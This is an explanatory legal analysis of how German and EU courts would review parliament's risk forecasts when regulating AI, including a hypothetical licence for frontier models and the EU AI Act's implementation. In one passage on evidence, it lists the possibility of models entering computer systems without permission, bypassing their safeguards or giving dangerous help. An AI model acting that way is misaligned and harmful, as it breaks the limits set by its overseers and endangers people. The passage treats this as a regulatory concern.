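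In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that Hesse's and Hamburg's rules on analysing stored data to prevent future crimes violated the right to control one's personal data. Linking stored data interferes with this right separately from the original collection, because it can reveal far more about a person than any single file. How serious the interference is depends on the data and methods that the statute allows. A serious interference requires at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty. Both states had allowed almost any data and any method without requiring such a danger. The court declared Hamburg's rule void and let Hesse apply its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

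hessenDATA did not use AI, as bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, from a Bavarian research institute, points out, but the statute's wording would have allowed it. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore set standards for self-learning systems too. It reasoned that such systems can refine police profiles of suspects or create new ones, and that machine learning can move so far from the original programming that nobody can check the results. It also warned of algorithmic discrimination and, where the software comes from private companies or foreign states, of hidden manipulation. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards.

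If a statute lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Parliament must also set the other basic limits itself. It may let the authorities settle technical details that need frequent updating, provided that they document and publish their rules.

| Subject | What parliament must settle | What it may leave to the authorities |
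|---|---|---|
| Data | Which databases police may link, and how far automatically; no data from bugged homes or remote computer searches | Technical requirements for labelling and separating data |
| Methods | No self-learning systems; basic limits on automation and on how the software matches data | The detailed design of the analysis |
| Access | Only specific, qualified officers, unless the data are already very limited | Technical access controls |

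The judges examined what the statute permitted, without requiring proof that hessenDATA had harmed an innocent person, so doubts about opaque software counted against the state that wanted to use it. When parliament restricts private AI, the same doubts support the restriction. A German legislature could therefore cite the judgment for the premise that self-learning systems are hard to scrutinise, but not to show how heavily it may burden a private developer, because the case was about police powers.

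The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether the existing procedural safeguards were sufficient for AI, because the complainants had not argued this point adequately. In mid-2026, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brought the case, had two more complaints pending against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### A hypothetical licence for the most capable models

A hypothetical statute shows how the doctrine would work for private AI. Suppose that no EU law applied and the Bundestag required a federal licence to offer the most capable AI models in Germany, defined as those that exceed a set score on capability tests. The licensing agency must grant the licence if the developer shows that the model, with its safeguards, will not give a layperson substantial help in making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Research inside a secured laboratory needs no licence, and the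 statute expires after four years. A developer whose application fails then complains to the Court.

The subject matter favours latitude, since AI changes at least as fast as the business conditions in the co-determination case and much of its development happens abroad. Parliament can form a reliable judgement on only some of the questions. Testers can find out a good deal about what an existing model can do, so parliament cannot claim ignorance about that, but nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade. Weighty interests are at stake on both sides, with market access on one and life and health on the other.

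Tenability review fits this combination best. Evident-error review seems too lenient for a law that can shut a company out of its main business. The best argument for intensive review is the pharmacy judgment of 1958, in which the Court struck down a Bavarian rule that let officials refuse a licence because existing pharmacies met local demand. But an applicant could do nothing about local demand, whereas a developer can improve a model until it passes. If parliament capped the number of licences or wrote a test that no model could pass, the comparison with the pharmacy case would be much stronger.

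The Court's review is somewhat less strict when a law protects people from danger to life. In the pandemic, the need to protect life and health helped keep the Court at tenability review, but the Court did not adopt the more lenient evident-error review. Under the sliding scale in the CERN order, the more serious the possible harm, the less probable it has to be. This would lower the probability of harm that parliament must show to justify the licence, but parliament would still have to gather evidence with the same care.

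The Court can also review a law more strictly when it removes protection for life. One of the Court's own examples of intensive review is its 1975 abortion decision, which concerned a law that partly withdrew criminal protection from unborn life. By that logic, the Court might review a law abolishing the licence more strictly than the law that introduced it, although its usual test for the duty to protect is lenient.

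### The evidence parliament would need

As in the co-determination case, the record should start with experience, which here means incidents. Parliament would need to know whether models had entered computer systems without permission, bypassed their safeguards or given someone dangerous help, in enough detail to distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake in how people set it up. It would also need test results from evaluators whom the developers do not pay, and evidence that the chosen score separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Without that evidence, Klaus's objection to broad classes would apply in full. The committee should hear experts who consider the danger exaggerated and obtain figures on what a licence would cost small companies.

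Klaus reports a German survey from April 2023 in which just under two thirds of respondents supported a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Such public fear can explain why parliament takes up a subject, but it does not make a forecast about the technology tenable.

The record also goes out of date quickly. In 2021, Schmidt and Vöneky's examples of high-risk products were mainly medical devices, trading systems and weapons. Klaus notes that when the European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, the mass use of chatbots only a few years later does not seem to have been foreseeable. Klaus adds that a law without rules for general-purpose AI would already have been obsolete in 2024.

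Klaus's own assessment of the more distant dangers has the same problem. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The linguist Emily Bender rejected this, and Klaus finds her argument very convincing. Whoever was right, the dispute was about a model from early 2023, and a parliament that relied on either side in late 2026 would be neglecting more than three years of newer material.

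### The proportionality test

Protecting life and health is a legitimate aim, and the low threshold for suitability helps parliament. The developer would object that anyone can download a foreign model and run it without asking the agency. This makes the law less effective but probably not unsuitable, since a suitable measure need not close every gap.

Necessity would be more contested, because the developer could name several milder measures. Liability takes effect only after the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay. A deposit secures the money but cannot undo deaths, and Schmidt and Vöneky intended it to supplement licensing. A sandbox like the one Eifert describes covers only companies that apply to join. The most serious alternative is a duty to test every model and report the results, combined with a power to ban any model that turns out to be dangerous. Parliament would have to explain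 why this would not protect people equally well. It could argue that a ban comes too late once users have copied a model, but it would need evidence that such copying happens.

Whether the burden is excessive depends on details such as deadlines for the agency's decision and the exemption for research. A complete ban on training such models would be much harder to defend because it would also cover experiments that never reach the public. Parliament itself should decide roughly which models need a licence and which dangers justify refusing one, by analogy with the police software judgment. The agency could update the individual tests in published rules. Kalkar supports this division of tasks, since the Court accepted an open reference to scientific knowledge in that case.

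The expiry date would also help the law survive. After four years, parliament could use the agency's files on every application to compare the dangers it had predicted with the test results. Renewing the law without considering those files would be much harder to defend.

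## How much latitude does the EU AI Act leave the German parliament?

The hypothetical licence assumed that no EU law applied, but the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 2024. Unlike a directive, it binds companies and authorities directly, without a German law to implement it. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, therefore made most of the risk assessments that would otherwise fall to the Bundestag. They chose which practices to ban (Article 5) and which uses count as high-risk (Article 6 and Annexes I and III). They also set the amount of training computation above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk (Article 51).

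The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A German licensing requirement for the most capable models would almost certainly conflict with the Act, because the Act already sets duties for the companies that provide such models and gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce them (Article 88). The EU treaties let a state add stricter rules after harmonisation, but only with the Commission's approval and new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment. The problem must also be specific to that state, and the danger that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon is not specific to Germany.

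*Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, concludes that the AI Act does not regulate AI exhaustively. Specialised law still determines whether a hospital or a machine builder may use a given system. However, the paper's examples of such law are also mostly EU rules, on medical devices, machinery and personal data, so a gap in the AI Act does not necessarily leave the Bundestag room to legislate.

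### Which fundamental rights apply

On 6 November 2019 the Court decided two cases on which catalogue of rights applies when a case involves EU law. Both complainants wanted old reports about themselves to be harder to find online.

In *Right to be forgotten I*, the Court upheld the complaint of a man convicted in 1982 of murdering two people on a yacht. The magazine Der Spiegel kept its reports on the case, with his full name, in a free online archive. EU data protection law lets member states make their own exceptions for the press, so the Court used the Basic Law as its primary standard. It presumed that the Basic Law also secures the level of protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, unless there are specific indications that it does not.

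In *Right to be forgotten II*, a company director wanted Google to stop listing a 2010 television report about her treatment of a dismissed employee. Because the EU had fully harmonised the rules on search engines, the Federal Constitutional Court directly applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for the first time, and it ruled against her. The Court does not apply the Basic Law's rights in such cases as long as EU rights offer sufficiently effective protection.

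Judges have to look at the individual provision to determine which decision applies, because a regulation can contain clauses that leave states a choice, and a directive can leave none. Suppose a German authority fines a company for selling recruitment software without the risk management that the AI Act requires. If the company argues that this duty is excessive, it is challenging an assessment by the EU legislature, and the Charter applies. German judges could not set the duty aside themselves. They would have to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, which held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that only it may declare an EU act invalid. If the company objects instead to a procedural rule that the Bundestag was free to design, judges apply the Basic Law first, along with the Bundestag's prerogative of assessment.

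### How EU judges review a forecast

The EU legislature also has discretion. Where a law requires political choices and complex assessments, the EU Court of Justice normally checks only whether the legislature made a manifest error or chose a manifestly inappropriate measure. This is close to evident-error review, the most lenient of the three German standards of review.

Two judgments show that the EU test can be stricter than it sounds. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the EU Court of Justice annulled a subsidy scheme for cotton because the Council had left some labour costs out of its calculations and had not examined the effect on local cotton-processing factories. The legislature must show that it considered all the relevant factors, which resembles the German tenability review. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies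 store everyone's connection data. It reasoned that a serious interference with basic rights narrows the legislature's discretion and calls for strict review. EU law therefore has rough counterparts to all three German levels, although its courts have not arranged them in a scale.

The EU precautionary principle determines what can justify a restriction while the science is unsettled. The leading example is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), decided by the EU's lower court. The Council had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, although the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban, holding that institutions may act before it is fully apparent that a risk is real and how serious it is, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment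 as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their experts' opinion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

If a company challenged the AI Act's high-risk classes, the court would therefore review them fairly leniently. The chapter on general-purpose models may be easier to challenge. The Council and the European Parliament added it after the Commission's 2021 proposal (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), so the impact assessment that came with the proposal is weak evidence for it, though the legislature could still rely on other material. The reach of the precautionary principle is also less certain, because judges developed it for health and the environment. It fits a faulty diagnostic system well, but it fits software that discriminates against job applicants less easily.

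### The choices that remain

The AI Act leaves national parliaments several decisions, but only some of them require a judgement about how dangerous AI is.

| Matter | Provision of the AI Act | What the Bundestag decides | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Articles 70, 74 and 77 | Who supervises whom | Organising enforcement |
| Fines | Article 99 | Penalties within EU ceilings, and whether public bodies pay | Mostly organising enforcement |
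| Regulatory sandboxes | Articles 57 and 58 | Who runs them and with what resources | Organising enforcement |
| Remote biometric identification by police | Articles 5(2) to 5(7) and 26(10) | Whether to allow it, and how narrowly | Assessing a risk |
| Worker protection | Article 2(11) | Rules more favourable to workers | Assessing a risk |
| Military, defence and national security | Article 2(3) | The whole subject, as far as EU law is concerned | Assessing a risk |

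Police use of biometrics is the clearest case in which the Act leaves parliament a choice. The Act forbids the police to identify people in public spaces in real time, for example by matching live camera images against a database of faces, except to find certain victims and missing persons, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. These exceptions apply only if national law provides for them, and parliament may adopt all, some or none. It may also set stricter rules than the Act does for identifying people from recordings. To decide, the Bundestag has to estimate how often the software will pick out the wrong person and how much it will help to prevent attacks. The Basic Law would be the primary standard of review, and the 2023 judgment on automated data analysis suggests that the Court would expect parliament to write the limits into the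 statute.

Worker protection gives the Bundestag its best opportunity for a precautionary rule against private companies. It could, for example, forbid employers to dismiss anyone on the basis of an AI system's score before researchers had established how often such scores are wrong. Employers would invoke their occupational freedom, and the Court would have to decide how strictly to review parliament's forecast. The AI Act's worker-protection clause covers only workers' rights in relation to AI that employers use, so it could not support a general licensing requirement for AI models.

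It is less clear whether member states may regulate the training of dangerous models. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market (Article 2(8)), which suggests that they may, but its first recital lists development among the things that states may not restrict. A German law on training would have to overcome this objection before the legislature's prerogative of assessment became relevant.

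### The KI-MIG

The KI-MIG, Germany's main statute under the AI Act, is almost entirely about organisation. It designates authorities and sets out procedures and fines. It came late, since member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day.

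The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that became the KI-MIG, describes implementation as mandatory and without alternatives. It adds that the duties of companies and citizens come from the AI Act, so the German law creates no new ones. Neither the bill's summary nor the recommendation of the Bundestag's digital committee mentions the prerogative of assessment. This is unsurprising, because a parliament implementing the EU legislature's risk assessment does not need to defend its own.

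The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, supervises AI unless the law names another body. It handles complaints, advises companies and runs at least one sandbox. The financial regulator BaFin covers AI in the financial services it supervises, and the authorities that already check products such as medical devices also check the AI inside them. For high-risk systems in policing, border control and justice, the law sets up a chamber inside the agency, made up of its president and vice-presidents. The government expected the law to cost public authorities about €49 million a year, two thirds of it in the states and municipalities.

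A few provisions contain a small judgement about risk. An organisation that fails to assess a high-risk system's effect on basic rights when required can be fined at most €50,000, while the AI Act allows up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. Public bodies pay no fines. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit a plan, but the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Parliament preferred speed to caution here, since the AI Act would have allowed Germany to require an explicit permit.

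### What critics disputed

*Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) criticised an earlier draft for letting a federal agency supervise how state authorities use AI, which might breach the Basic Law's separation of federal and state administration. The later bill left supervision of those authorities to the states. Braun and colleagues also doubted that the chamber was independent enough, since it had no budget of its own and its members had no statutory duty to know data protection law. They would have preferred the federal data protection commissioner. The bill kept the chamber, with the agency's leaders as its members.

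Others wanted more centralisation. The Bundesrat (2026) asked on 27 March for the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products as well, but the Bundestag's committee left the relevant paragraph of the bill unchanged. DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, called the supervisory structure partly opaque. In committee, the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained.

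None of these objections depends on a forecast about AI. Judges could interpret the Basic Law to decide whether a federal agency may supervise a state school's software, and they would not need to know how reliable the software is.

The Bundestag committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) adds a form of monitoring by requiring the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years. The criteria include the authorities' resources, how well they cooperate and how much bureaucracy companies face. The evaluation does not have to examine whether the AI Act's risk classes match the dangers. A resolution in the same document commits the committee to consult experts from science, business, civil society and public administration every six months. Those sessions could give the Bundestag some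 of the evidence it would need for a law of its own.

### AI in migration offices

A second bill requires parliament to use more of its own judgement. The Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary news item of 1 October, reports that the federal government wants migration authorities to use more AI. The bill's short title begins "KI-Mig", but the bill is unrelated to the KI-MIG.

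The AI Act classes several uses of AI in migration and asylum as high-risk, including systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. That classification imposes duties on providers and authorities but does not give an authority permission to use the system or process applicants' data. The Bundestag therefore has to decide whether the expected gain in speed or consistency justifies the risk of error, and what safeguards officials need.

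In this case the prerogative would support a law that expands the use of AI. The Court would have good reason to limit the prerogative, because the state itself would be interfering with people's control over their data, and a wrong decision on asylum could send someone back to mortal danger. Parliament would need evidence about error rates for different groups of applicants. A general expectation that AI saves time would hardly be enough. EU law regulates much of the asylum procedure, so the Basic Law would not govern every clause, and some provisions could fall under the Charter.

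### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to any system, including migration software. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the Council and the European Parliament agreed to one in mid-2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Start now in force |
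|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the forecast for technical standards proved wrong. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. National supervision was also behind schedule, including in Germany.

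Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and concludes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only bought itself more time. She is right that the delay itself left the demands in place. But the high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone, so the EU legislature had no experience to judge their strictness by. It corrected its forecast of how soon companies and authorities would be ready. The delay is therefore little evidence of how the EU would react if it found that it had misjudged the dangers themselves.

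The Act provides for such corrections by requiring the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year (Article 112) and allowing it to amend the high-risk list itself within limits (Article 7). This resembles the German duty to monitor and correct, except that the Bundestag cannot amend the lists. If German experts found that an unlisted use of AI was dangerous, parliament would usually have to work through the federal government, which must take the Bundestag's position into account when it negotiates in the Council (Article 23 of the Basic Law).
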